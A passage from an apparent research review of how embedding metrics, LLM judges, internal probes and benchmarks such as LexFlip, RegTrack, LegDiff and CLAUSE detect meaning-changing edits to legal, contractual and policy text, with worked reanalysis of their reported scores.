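| LLM judge with the FrJUDGE rubric | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE, an embedding model | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore with CamemBERT | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

All seven embedding and BERTScore methods had margins between 0.022 and 0.039. They were less sensitive to the edits than token Jaccard, which uses no language model and counts "must" and "may" as completely different words.

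All seven methods scored the identical sentence above the edited one every time, so even where the margin was small, a threshold set just below the maximum would catch all the edits. It would also flag nearly every harmless rewording. LexFlip cannot measure this error because it has no control group of paraphrases. Deng's test does include paraphrases, and embedding models could barely separate them from the test's sentences with a different meaning.

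The missing control matters more for the entailment model, which looks best in the table. Baral scored each pair in both directions and took the lower score. Either direction alone gave a margin below 0.48, so checking both helped a lot. But the model's scores for sentences paired with themselves averaged only 0.784, and just 1.3% of them reached 0.99. With scores this low for identical sentences, the model will probably wrongly flag many paraphrases as changes in meaning.

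Baral also warns that the edits resemble contrasts in NLI training data, such as "all" versus "some" or pairs of opposites. The entailment model may have responded to a familiar pattern rather than to the legal effect.

Some kinds of edit were much harder to detect than others. These are the average margins across all 13 methods that Baral tested, including the weakest:

| Edit | Number of pairs | Average margin |
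|---|---|---|
| Negation removed | 21 | 0.333 |
| "before" and "after" exchanged | 9 | 0.272 |
| Amount multiplied by ten | 21 | 0.256 |
| "must" to "may" | 82 | 0.241 |
| "may" to "must" | 111 | 0.167 |
| "all the" to "some" | 42 | 0.153 |
| "and" and "or" exchanged | 53 | 0.069 |
| "insurer" and "insured" exchanged | 14 | 0.035 |

Swapping *assureur* (insurer) and *assuré* (insured) moves a duty from one side of the contract to the other, yet it had the least effect of the edits listed here. The two French words look alike and appear in the same sentences.

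The low figure for "and" and "or" may be partly correct, because swapping them in a permission such as "may cancel by phone or by email" can leave the customer's options unchanged. Baral assigned the labels by definition and did not ask lawyers to check them, so the set could contain edits that don't change the meaning.

### Why the judge gave 6.69 out of 10

The LLM judge, a DeepSeek model, rated each pair five times using the FrJUDGE rubric. It gave identical sentences an average of 10.00 and unrelated sentences 1.06, so it would do well on both sanity checks. It gave the edited sentences 6.69, even though Baral had designed every edit to change the law.

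Much of this leniency comes from the rubric. A clause whose only fault is a reversed duty counts as having one error. After the deduction, it scores 9 points if the judge puts it in the top bracket and 5 if the judge puts it in the middle one. An average of 6.69 would fit a mixture of the two. The rubric suits simplifications, which can have several small faults, but it cannot record that a single fault reverses the clause.

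Baral tested this explanation by giving the same model different prompts. The margin was 0.421 with a prompt that followed the rubric closely. It rose to 0.687, slightly above the entailment model's margin, with a short instruction that left out the four kinds of error. Repeating a run with the same prompt changed the margin by only 0.002. The model could evidently detect many more of the changes than its scores under the rubric reflected. However, these figures come from one model, and Baral had to reconstruct the rubric from its published description.

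The judge also gave an average score of 4.72 when "must" became "may" but 8.02 when "may" became "must", and changing the prompt did not remove this gap. Baral concludes that the judge was rating how serious the change was rather than whether the two texts were legally equivalent. Removing an insurer's duty to pay can leave someone without cover, which may seem worse than turning an option into a duty. But the second edit can also do harm, for instance by telling policyholders they must take a step that the law makes optional.

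Another possible reason is that "must" entails "may". A judge that mainly looks for lost content will find nothing missing when an edit changes "may" to "must", but it can detect the lost duty when an edit changes "must" to "may".

Negated sentences could also contribute to the high scores. "The insurer may not refuse" and "The insurer must not refuse" both forbid refusal, and the French verbs work in much the same way. If the 111 edits from "may" to "must" include sentences like these, the high scores for those sentences are correct.

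### Length as a predictor of legal ratings

Baral also ran the methods on FrJUDGE to see how well they predicted the law students' ratings. The best predictor apart from the LLM judge was the difference in length between the original and the simplification:

| Method | Correlation with average rating on FrJUDGE | Margin on LexFlip |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with the rubric | 0.755 | 0.370 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 | 0.011 |
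| BERTScore with FlauBERT, the best semantic metric | 0.482 | 0.035 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.395 | 0.670 |

For comparison, a single student's ratings correlated with the mean of the other four students' ratings at 0.597 on average. Length therefore predicted the average rating slightly better than a trained human did. But a measure of length detects almost none of the edits in LexFlip, since swapping "must" for "may" leaves the number of words unchanged.

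The students' scoring method explains the result. They deducted a point for each omission, omissions were the most common error, and omissions shorten a text. A metric can therefore predict the ratings well by measuring how much shorter the text has become. JUDGEBERT's correlation of 0.74 may partly reflect the same shortcut, but Baral did not include JUDGEBERT in the comparison.

The ratings are also noisy. Three of the students gave an average rating of 7.61 and the other two gave 4.34, and on 63% of the passages the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. The average of five ratings is a steadier target than one student's ratings, so a metric can beat the figure for a single student without being better than an expert. This steadiness does not show that the average measures legal equivalence.

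Across the 13 methods, the rank correlation between predicting the ratings and reacting to LexFlip was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.75. This interval is too wide to show whether the two abilities are related. A developer who picks a metric for its agreement with human ratings cannot assume that it will detect a reversed duty.

### What changes inside the model

A model could represent a change in meaning internally even if neither its embeddings nor its answers show it. Language models process text in a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes these vectors as input, to test what information can be extracted from them.

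Deng had models process the two sentences of each PAWS pair separately, and a probe given both vectors performed close to chance. When the models processed the sentences together, a probe on the final token reached an AUC of about 0.90 to 0.96 for Llama 3, Mistral and all but the smallest Qwen2.5 models. Replacing the second sentence with one from another pair brought the result back to chance, so the input format alone did not explain it.

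The separate vectors still contain some of the relevant information. Deng trained larger classifiers on about 49,000 pairs of separately processed sentences, and the best reached AUCs between 0.68 and 0.87. The probe on sentences processed together needed about 1,200 pairs. This favours putting two versions of a rule in one prompt over comparing their stored embeddings.

Reading two texts together is not always enough for a model to tell whether they mean the same thing. Deng also tested rerankers, which read a query and a passage together to improve search results. One scored 0.94, but others trained to judge relevance scored around 0.55, no better than ordinary embeddings. Another option is to retrain embedding models on PAWS. This raised AUC to as much as 0.93 in Deng's experiments, but made the models much worse at rating general similarity. Their rank correlation with human ratings on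 a standard test fell from 0.87–0.90 to about 0.61.

The probes also help explain why Llama 3 did so badly when it answered in words. A probe halfway through its layers had an AUC of 0.90, but this fell to 0.73 by the end, and the model's stated answers reached only about 0.61. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUC barely fell, from 0.95 to 0.94. A model that calls two clauses equivalent may therefore have computed the difference but not used it in its answer.

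Other studies disagree about which layers best represent meaning. Acevedo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 represented paraphrases very differently in its early layers and much more similarly in its central ones. Their paraphrases included "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". They estimated each sentence's meaning by averaging the vectors of its translations into six languages. Removing this estimate from the sentence vectors made paraphrases less similar but had little effect on the similarity between sentences with the same grammar, which suggests that the model stores meaning and grammar partly separately.

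However, the sentences with the same grammatical structure in that study were about unrelated things, so a fairly rough representation of meaning would be enough to tell them apart. Rizwan and colleagues used near-copies with different meanings and got worse results. In the models they tested, confusion between paraphrases and these near-copies was often greatest in the middle layers, and it declined in later layers but never disappeared.

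*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) examines how edits to a prompt affect the relationships between its token vectors. In one example, Alice is left of Bob and the question is who is on the left. Changing "left of" to "right of" reverses the answer, while renaming Alice and Bob preserves the structure of the problem. Across 50 such comparisons in two small models, reversing the relation changed the late layers more than renaming the people did. Part of this difference comes from the measure, which compares the correct answer with the wrong one and so shifts when the correct answer changes.

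The result did not fully hold for ordinary language. When Eliasof used natural rewrites, those that preserved the meaning also caused large internal changes, sometimes larger than those caused by edits that altered it. A monitor that flagged an amendment whenever a model's internal vectors changed a lot would therefore make the same errors as token Jaccard, raising false alarms on thorough rewording and missing a change from "must" to "may".

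## Sorting real amendments into substantive and editorial

An act that amends a law often mixes substantive and editorial edits. It may raise a threshold in one paragraph, correct a citation in the next and rename a government office throughout. Companies that must comply with the law mainly want to know which edits require them to do something differently. Several recent datasets classify edits on this basis, with an edit counted as substantive if it changes how a regulated party must behave and editorial if it doesn't.

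### The behaviour-change test

*RegTrack* (Yu, Li and Ostarek, 2026), a benchmark of amendments to European Union law, gave its annotators a short version of this test. An edit is a modification if it requires a manufacturer to change its behaviour or reporting, and a rewording if the manufacturer can carry on exactly as before. Annotators can apply the test quickly because they only have to imagine one company and ask what it would do differently.

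Read literally, the test misses edits that relax a rule. If an amendment limits a duty to report any outage so that it covers only major ones, an operator that already reports every outage can carry on as before, so the edit would count as a rewording. New exceptions, new permissions and longer deadlines raise the same problem. The guidelines also define a semantic change as any change in legal meaning, including a change in scope, and that definition correctly classes these edits as semantic. The guidelines don't specify whether the test or the definition takes priority.

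*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) avoids the problem by asking instead whether a regulated party *would* change how it complies. An operator that no longer had to report minor outages would probably stop reporting them. The prompt that *DOCKET* uses for US rules lists new exceptions among the substantive changes.

Under any wording, annotators can still miss edits that matter only in rare cases. An annotator who imagines a typical operator may see no reason for that operator to act differently when "more than 500 customers" becomes "500 or more", because the change affects only operators with exactly 500 customers.

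Fan and Yao checked whether people can apply the test consistently, using 150 obligations from proposed US environmental rules and their final versions. They each labelled the obligations separately, without seeing their similarity classifier's output. Their Cohen's kappa on whether a change was editorial or substantive was 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

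The classifier did much worse, with a kappa of only 0.14 against the final human labels. It compared the vectors of the two versions, treating a cosine similarity between 0.85 and 0.95 as an editorial change and one between 0.55 and 0.85 as a substantive change. Among 116 obligations that had each drawn comments from at least five people or organisations, the classifier labelled 58 changes as editorial and 58 as substantive, while the human labels were 15 editorial, 100 substantive and one unchanged. Most of its errors were therefore missed changes, as expected from the LexFlip results, this time on edits by a real regulator.

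A language model's label for the same edit can also depend on the prompt. *DOCKET* first used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to sort changes into 14 types. It then took 5,457 changes that the model had called cosmetic and asked the model to choose between "cosmetic" and "substantive", with a list of criteria for each. The model reclassified 1,972 of them, or 36%, as substantive. Some of these reversals may be false alarms, because the second prompt also included an instruction to prefer "substantive" when in doubt. Still, a compliance team that relied on the first round could have ignored many substantive changes.

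### How RegTrack assigns labels

RegTrack contains 4,772 entries from 18 versions of six EU acts on the environment, transport and emissions. Most entries pair an article, paragraph or numbered point with its counterpart in the next version.

| Label | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The text is identical | 3,545 |
| Rewording | The text differs but the legal meaning is the same | 71 |
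| Reference update | Only a citation differs, and the obligation is the same | 10 |
| Semantic change | The legal meaning differs | 266 |
| Addition | The provision is new | 677 |
| Deletion | The provision has gone | 203 |

A program first suggested a label for each entry. It suggested "no change" for identical texts, "reference update" for new citations, and "semantic change" for changed numbers, dates or units. For the rest, it suggested "rewording" if the texts were more than 85% similar and "semantic change" if they were not. Two computer science researchers who work on legal text then checked each suggestion independently, and a third settled any disagreements. The first two rarely disagreed (kappa = 0.93).

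However, both annotators saw the program's suggestion, which may have influenced them, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The program would have suggested "rewording" for an edit from "must" to "may", because that edit leaves the text very similar and changes no number or citation. An annotator who accepted too many suggestions would therefore miss the same minimal edits that similarity scores miss.

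Of the 347 provisions in the dataset that remained in the law with altered text, 266 (77%) changed in meaning. Legislators seldom amend a law just to improve its wording. A program that flagged every difference in wording as substantive would be right about three times in four without understanding the law.

One of the two cases that Yu and colleagues publish as likely errors comes from the EU directive on emissions trading. Companies under this scheme hand in allowances to cover their emissions. The old text required each member state to recognise allowances issued by another when an operator or aircraft operator used them to meet its obligations. The June 2023 version added shipping companies. The two versions share 28 of the 31 distinct words that appear in either, a token Jaccard of 0.90, so a similarity score could easily make the edit look trivial.

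Yu and colleagues label this sentence a semantic change and describe shipping companies as an additional obligated actor. The label is right, but the description is doubtful because the sentence places its duty on member states, which must now recognise allowances that shipping companies use. Another paragraph sets the shipping companies' own obligations, and this one helps them comply. An annotator who asked only whether a *manufacturer* must act differently would answer no. The behaviour-change test works here only if it covers everyone the rule affects, including governments.

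### Scores with the matching provision supplied

Yu and colleagues kept the emissions trading directive for tuning and tested models on the other five acts, which supply 799 entries. In the first classification task, each model received the old and new text of a provision and chose one of four labels. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, did best, with a reported macro-F1 of 0.916. In a harder task, a model had to find the matching provision in the other version before classifying the change, and DeepSeek's macro-F1 fell to 0.568.

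The scores for each label are more informative:

| Label | Entries in the test set | DeepSeek-V3.2, match supplied | gpt-oss-120b, match supplied | DeepSeek-V3.2, must find match | Best embedding model, must find match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 471 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.984 |
| Rewording | 7 | 0.923 | 0.933 | 0.000 | 0.267 |
| Reference update | 4 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.364 | 0.182 |
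| Semantic change | 75 | 0.973 | 0.899 | 0.394 | 0.393 |
| Addition | 170 | – | – | 0.907 | 0.973 |
| Deletion | 72 | – | – | 0.779 | 0.802 |

Yu and colleagues do not print the counts in the second column, but the counts can be worked out from their accuracy figures. When models had to find the counterparts of reworded provisions, nearly all had an accuracy of 0, 0.571, 0.714 or 0.857. These are 0, 4, 5 and 6 divided by 7, so the test set almost certainly contains seven rewordings. The same reasoning gives the other counts, and they all add up to exactly 799.

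The F1 scores then show how many mistakes DeepSeek made, because F1 equals 2c / (2c + e), where c is the number of correct answers for a label and e is the number of missed cases plus wrong uses. For rewordings, the F1 of 0.923 is 12/13, so DeepSeek recognised six of the seven and never used the label wrongly. For semantic changes, the F1 of 0.973 is 144/148, so it recognised 72 of the 75 and used the label wrongly once. It made five mistakes across all 557 pairs.

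That is an impressive result on missed changes. The evidence on false alarms is much weaker, because the test set has only 11 harmless edits (seven rewordings and four reference updates). DeepSeek labelled one of them a semantic change, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 40%.

A high F1 on semantic changes is also easy to get, because 75 of the 86 altered provisions are semantic changes. A program that gave every altered provision that label would score 0.93. DeepSeek scored higher, at 0.97, but gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.90.

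At least two of DeepSeek's three missed changes must have been semantic changes that it labelled as reference updates, since no other combination fits the scores. The mistake is understandable because, under the guidelines, a new citation counts as a semantic change if it alters the obligation, and a model cannot check that without reading the cited laws. For example, an amendment to the rules on scrapped vehicles replaced a reference to a 1975 waste directive with one to its 2008 successor and added a duty to follow the "waste hierarchy". The added duty makes this a semantic change, but if the drafters had changed only the citation, the correct label would have depended on what the two directives required.

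The reported macro-F1 of 0.916 is also slightly too high. DeepSeek's four scores average 0.874, and the reported figure is higher only because it includes two perfect scores for additions and deletions, which this task excludes. The benchmark's figures for embedding models have the same problem, but its figures for most simpler methods do not. Without the extra scores, the best embedding model drops from 0.709 to 0.564, just above the 0.556 scored by a program that counts the character edits between two texts.

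The prompt for this task named the four labels but did not define them, so the models were not given the behaviour-change test. DeepSeek's default interpretation of "semantic change" happened to match the annotators' labels closely. A company with a narrower definition of "substantive" would still have to test whether models can apply it.

### Finding the matching provision

Compliance teams have to work out for themselves which provisions match between versions. Amendments insert paragraphs, split articles and move text to other sections, so paragraph 4 of the new version may correspond to paragraph 3 of the old. The edits can also be a small part of the document. In one amendment to a UK act, *VersionRAG* (2025) counted four changed lines out of 351. Among 259 pairs of versions, 12 differed only in editorial notes about when the text took effect.

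In RegTrack's harder task, a model received one provision and every candidate from the other version. An answer with the wrong counterpart counted as wrong, even if the label was right. In a separate test of matching alone, DeepSeek found the counterpart for 72% of semantic changes and 86% of identical provisions. For deleted provisions, it correctly reported that there was no match only 39% of the time, so it often paired a deleted provision with one that merely resembled it.

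Poor matching doesn't explain the whole drop in DeepSeek's scores, though. It found the counterparts of five of the seven rewordings when matching was its only task, but its F1 on rewordings was zero when it also had to choose a label. The prompt is a likely cause, because it described "no change" as text that is "identical or nearly identical", whereas the annotators reserved that label for identical text. A provision with one new word is nearly identical, so a model that followed the prompt would label it "no change" and be marked wrong. The other language models received the same prompt and scored at most 0.05 on rewordings.

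Overall accuracy hides these failures because only 86 of the 799 test entries are edited provisions. One embedding model, trained on EU legislation, got all 86 wrong, apparently by labelling them as deletions. Its overall accuracy was still 0.892, higher than DeepSeek's 0.870.

Matching errors also affect what a user sees. If a system fails to recognise a provision that has moved, it reports a deletion and an addition, which look like two substantive changes when there may have been none. *DOCKET* used OpenAI's GPT-5 to review the matches between proposed and final rules in 7,574 US rulemakings. The review found 1,966 cases in which a "removed" provision and a "new" one were the same, 1,770 pairs that should not have been matched at all, and 785 provisions paired with the wrong counterpart.

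Ordinary software can do much of this work. It can find identical text and use article numbers to suggest matches, as Yu and colleagues did when they prepared the dataset. A language model could then classify only the provisions whose text had changed, which DeepSeek did well.

### Marking the exact words that changed

A label for a whole provision doesn't show a lawyer which passages to check. *Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs* (Rykov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) gives models the harder task of dividing two paragraphs into matching passages and labelling each pair. Its benchmark, LegDiff, uses 154 pairs of paragraphs from amendments to nine Russian legal codes, including the tax and labour codes.

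Annotators marked two kinds of change, contradictions and additions. A contradiction puts an incompatible value, such as a different deadline, in the same place. An addition is information that appears in only one of the paragraphs. The researchers treated the remaining text as equivalent, used Claude Opus 4.6 to paraphrase it, and checked the results by hand. Each pair therefore combines a real amendment with artificial rewording, so a model cannot succeed by flagging every difference, a control that LexFlip lacked.

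The researchers also tested the models before they added the paraphrases. The baseline was difflib, a standard programming tool that finds matching strings of text. They counted each replacement it found as a contradiction and each insertion or removal as an addition. The scores are F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Contradictions | Additions | Equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with paraphrasing | 29.8 | 72.5 | 52.7 |
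| Claude Opus 4.6, with paraphrasing | 23.2 | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| difflib, with paraphrasing | 7.6 | 34.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.2, without paraphrasing | 44.4 | 70.5 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without paraphrasing | 40.8 | 68.2 | 96.3 |
| difflib, without paraphrasing | 40.2 | 60.2 | 100.0 |

(The scores for each class are safer to use than the published averages, because GPT-5.2's averages do not equal the means of its class scores.)

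The metric behind GPT-5.2's score of 29.8 on contradictions penalises a model both for missing a contradiction and for marking slightly different words from the annotators, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 missed 70% of them. A pair of passages counts as correct only if both have a token Jaccard of at least 0.8 with the annotators' passages. Suppose an amendment changes "within 72 hours" to "within 24 hours". The annotators were supposed to mark only the words that differ, "72" and "24". A model that marked "72 hours" and "24 hours" would have found the right change, but one shared word out of two gives a Jaccard of 0.5. The metric would then count two errors, one for missing the annotators' pair and one for reporting a pair they didn't mark.

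Rykov and colleagues also scored GPT-5.2 with looser and stricter requirements for overlap:

| Minimum overlap | Contradictions | Additions | Equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 93.1 |
| 0.50 | 42.6 | 72.5 | 90.5 |
| 0.80 (standard) | 29.8 | 72.5 | 52.7 |
| 0.99 | 17.0 | 59.3 | 22.7 |

GPT-5.2 evidently recognised most of the paraphrased text as equivalent and lost points mainly for dividing it differently. Contradictions are a more serious problem, since the score stays near 50 even with the loosest requirement. The published scores do not show how many of the remaining errors were missed changes and how many were contradictions that GPT-5.2 labelled as additions. Mislabelling a contradiction as an addition would matter less to a lawyer, who would still see that something had changed.

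Without paraphrasing, GPT-5.2 beat difflib, a basic text comparison tool, by only four points on contradictions. On a smaller English set of 44 paragraph pairs, difflib scored slightly higher, 43.6 to 41.2. After paraphrasing, GPT-5.2 led on the English set by 27.9 to 14.3. When a revision leaves most of the text alone, difflib already finds many of the relevant words. A language model is more useful when someone has rewritten the whole paragraph and also changed its substance.

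Training on similar examples helped with only part of the task. Rykov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, on 907 artificial revisions they had generated. Its score on equivalents rose from 46.4 to 64.6, above GPT-5.2's, but its score on contradictions stayed at about 10. It may have learned how the annotators divided passages without getting better at spotting incompatible ones.

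### Looking for a planted flaw without the original

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) reach a much gloomier conclusion about how models handle small changes to legal text. Their benchmark, CLAUSE, contains more than 7,500 altered contracts based on ContractNLI and CUAD, a collection of commercial contracts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash planted the flaws, which include vague duties, missing terms and inconsistent definitions. Some flaws conflict with another part of the contract and others with US law. A second Gemini model filtered the results. Three language-processing researchers then reviewed a quarter of the planted flaws and accepted 98.6% of that sample.

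The simplest task was to say, "yes" or "no", whether a contract contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1 scores on the CUAD contracts. For contracts with a planted ambiguity that conflicted with the law, it had a recall of 91.8%, a precision of 48.7% and an accuracy of 48.1%. These figures imply that it also answered "yes" for about 95% of the contracts without a planted flaw. It could hardly tell the two groups apart, and its F1 of 0.64 is slightly below the 0.66 from always answering "yes".

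Some of those false alarms may point to real flaws. Commercial contracts often contain vague terms and inconsistent clauses before researchers add more, and Roy Choudhury and colleagues asked about *any* discrepancy. If a model reported a real flaw in an original contract, the scoring would count that as an error.

In the second task, models received only altered contracts and had to say whether the flaw conflicted with the contract itself, conflicted with outside law or did not exist. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 64% on CUAD and from 48% to 73% on ContractNLI. Since every contract contained a flaw, guessing at random between the two kinds of conflict would be right about half the time. In the third task, models had to locate and explain the flaws. When a flaw conflicted with a law, they cited the right law less than 14% of the time on average.

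These results look very different from DeepSeek's five mistakes in 557, mainly because the tasks differ. In RegTrack's simpler task, a model sees both versions of one provision and can work out what changed. In most of CLAUSE, it sees only a finished contract. One example in the prompts used to plant flaws changes a duty to give employees meal breaks into a promise to encourage them. Anyone who sees both sentences can tell that the duty has gone, but someone who sees only the second has to know that some states require meal breaks to spot the flaw.

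Many substantive amendments leave no flaw in the new text. Yu and colleagues give the example of a target that rises from 37.5% to 55%. Each version makes sense by itself, so a reader cannot detect the change from the new text alone. CLAUSE measures how well models audit a contract, so its scores cannot show how often models would miss a change between two drafts.

The models tested also differ. Roy Choudhury and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and two of Google's smaller Gemini models, all much weaker than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The strongest models of late 2026, which don't include those two, have no published scores on any of these three benchmarks.

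### Negotiated contracts and privacy policies

Companies that negotiate contracts sometimes sort edits by whether they can accept them, rather than by whether the edits are substantive. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this, built with Con Edison, the New York utility. A simple classifier that used embeddings correctly sorted 84.7% of 430 real revisions into acceptable and unacceptable. A Llama model given similar past revisions as examples sorted 65.7% correctly.

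The embedding classifier succeeds even though embeddings do poorly on minimal edits, because it only has to learn which kinds of clause the company usually rejects. An acceptable revision may preserve the meaning exactly or make a real concession that the company can live with. Topollai and colleagues report that the classifier's mistakes tended to be on revisions where it had low confidence, so the system can pass those to an expert for review.

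Privacy policies would be a natural place to test whether models can detect substantive changes, because companies revise them often and few users reread them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do well at reading a single policy. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested them on ten policies and found that they outperformed older specialised tools in almost every category, but it did not test whether they could compare versions of a policy.

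Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 past versions of AI companies' privacy policies for *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. They used difflib to match sentences between versions, which produced 3,463 edits. Two of the researchers sorted the edits by topic, such as data collection or users' rights, but did not label whether each edit changed what the company could do with people's data. The study also did not test a language model as a judge. For *NitiBench+* (2026), people labelled amendments to Thai law by whether each one changed the rule or only its phrasing.

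Tao and colleagues also found that some companies had replaced the names of specific privacy laws with broader phrases. Such an edit would be a hard case for the behaviour-change test. If a company changes a promise to follow the EU's data protection law into a promise to follow "applicable law", it must still obey the EU law wherever that law applies. But for users elsewhere, the edit may remove protections that local law does not require.

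## Applying an edited rule

A model that applies a rule usually sees only one version of it. For example, a shop's chatbot answers refund requests under this month's policy and is not asked about last month's. It succeeds if its decisions match the current policy. This is hard to check because the old and new policies probably agree on most requests, so a chatbot that still follows the old one can look reliable for a long time.

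A model applying an edited rule should change its verdicts in the cases the edit affects if the edit changes what the rule requires, and should keep every verdict the same if only the wording changes. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A model that ignores the rule and gives its usual verdicts will not change them after a rewording. A model that answers almost at random will change many verdicts after a real amendment, but it will change just as many after a rewording.

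### Controls for a test of edited rules

Suppose an amendment lowers the threshold in the outage clause from "more than 500 customers" to "more than 400", while a separate edit changes "more than 500" to "over 500". Two unreported outages are enough to show what a test needs:

| Edit | 450 customers affected | 2,000 customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| "more than 500" to "more than 400" | Changes from no breach to breach | Breach under both versions |
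| "more than 500" to "over 500" | No breach under either version | Breach under both versions |

The verdict should change in only one of the four comparisons. A model that had simply become stricter after the amendment would pass a test limited to that comparison. Adding an outage that affected 50 customers would reveal the problem, because that outage is not a breach under any of these versions.

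A tester also has to know how much a model's answers vary when the meaning of the prompt stays the same. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines experiments that change one detail of a prompt to see whether the answer changes, and it likens choosing a baseline to choosing a control condition. One of its baselines is a set of meaning-preserving paraphrases, since models are known to react to arbitrary phrasing. Another check is to run the unchanged prompt repeatedly, because language models normally pick their words partly at random and can give different verdicts on the same prompt. The effect of a targeted edit should exceed that random variation.

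For example, a model might answer "breach" for the 450-customer outage in 10% of runs under the old clause and 60% under the new one. If paraphrases of the old clause produce rates from 5% to 45%, much of the increase could come from the wording. If they all produce about 10%, the model is almost certainly responding to the new threshold.

Tests of edited rules have one advantage over many other tests of this kind, which is that the right answer is known on both sides. A tester can require the model to be right before and after the edit, instead of counting every change as a success. Guessing between two verdicts meets that requirement a quarter of the time. (Rules on which competent readers disagree need a different test, because they don't supply a single right answer.)

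### A flipped word in a coding problem

Programming problems are convenient tests of the first half of the standard because each problem states what a program must do, and a computer can check whether the program does it. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They had Claude Sonnet 4 swap one important word at a time, such as "max" for "min", up to ten times in succession. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote programs for the edited problems.

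The researchers ran these programs on the tests for the original problems. A program that still passes probably solves the old problem rather than the edited one. With the rest of the prompt intact, 46% of the programs passed, so the edits changed the other 54% in some way.

However, a program can fail the old tests without doing the new task, for example if it crashes or does something that matches neither version of the problem. The models failed on about 8–15% of the problems before the edits, so some of the 54% would have failed anyway. Conversely, Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some edited problems may be compatible with the old tests, in which case a correct new program would count as a failure to react. They recommend writing new tests for each edited problem, which would remove both sources of error.

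The 54% is also an average over one to ten swaps. Pass rates on the old tests fell as swaps accumulated, and by the tenth they were below 30% for most of the models without extended reasoning. The models therefore probably reacted less to a single swap, the closest match to a minimal edit, than the average suggests. The experiment took one answer per prompt at a setting that allows some randomness and had no control group of harmless paraphrases, so it can't separate reactions to the edit from ordinary variation.

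Extended reasoning did not clearly help. After word swaps, the reasoning versions passed the old tests 1.6 percentage points more often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the difference was not statistically significant. All six models date from 2025, and nobody has published results from the same test on the strongest models of late 2026.

### The pull of a familiar version

A model can misapply an edited rule because it has memorized the original. Its training data may include hundreds of copies of a well-known statute or puzzle, which makes the usual version easy to reproduce from a few cues. If a prompt changes one word of that text, nearly all the other words still match the familiar version. The prompt and the training data then conflict on the changed word, which the model needs to get right to apply the edited rule.

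The US rule on breaches of health data requires notice to the government when a breach affects 500 or more people. Suppose a hospital adds its own policy that requires a report to its board when a breach affects "more than 500" people. A model that has seen the federal threshold many times might apply it to the hospital's policy and wrongly tell staff to report a breach affecting exactly 500 people to the board. The model would make the same mistake if it had misread "more than 500", so one wrong answer does not show the cause.

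Ismailov and Asanova found better evidence of this pull when they deleted words instead of swapping them. When they deleted most of the problem text but kept the original function name, about 85% of the programs passed the original tests. The models had probably recognised a familiar problem and filled in what was missing. When the researchers also replaced the function name with the neutral word "solved", the median pass rate fell to 65%.

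The same replacement made the models more responsive to swapped words, and the share of programs that still passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. Memory may not explain all of this effect. If the text asks for a minimum but the function is still called, say, "maxScore", the prompt contradicts itself, and a programmer might reasonably wonder which instruction is the mistake. Amended policies can contain similar leftovers, such as a heading or a worked example that still describes the old rule.

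A cleaner experiment would make the same edit to a famous rule and to an invented rule of the same form, leaving nothing in either that still reflects the old version. A model that followed the edit in the invented rule but not in the famous one would very likely be relying on memory. Developers can train the model on the revised text, but a user who edits a prompt has to rely on the model to follow the edit.

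Legal tasks do not always depend much on remembered text. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) asked models to choose the correct holding, the legal conclusion for which one court opinion cites another. The researchers replaced the real citations with artificial ones, which changed roughly 10% of a typical prompt. Macro-F1 fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, which suggests that the models were not recalling famous cases. This is a gentler test than editing a rule, because the artificial citations only removed a cue to what the models might remember, while an edited rule contradicts what they may remember.

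### Thirty affected cases and thirty controls

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tests edited rules on both cases the edits affect and cases they don't. The researchers built a small model that checks an AI agent's proposed actions against written policies, then edited the policies without retraining the model. The edits covered who may receive a message, review before publication, where data may be stored, how long it may be kept, and authorization for security work.

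For each subject, the researchers wrote six cases in which the edit should reverse the verdict and six in which it should make no difference. For example, one policy lets an agent send public announcements to people at the company or its partners, and the edit removes the partners. An announcement to a partner then becomes a violation, while one to a colleague still complies.

The model gives two separate answers. One says whether the action complies with the policy, and the other says whether the action is safe. In this experiment, both should have changed in the same cases, but they made opposite kinds of error:

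| Output | Correct when the verdict should change | Correct when it should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The compliance output had to be right both before and after the edit to count as correct on an affected case. Six of its nine failures were on data retention and the other three were on security work. All six of the safety output's errors were also on retention, where the edit cut the maximum from 90 days to 30. The published examples show what happened:

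| Proposed retention | Limit in the policy | Correct verdict | Compliance output | Safety output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | Allowed | Compliant | Safe |
| 90 days | 30 days | Violation | Compliant | Unsafe |
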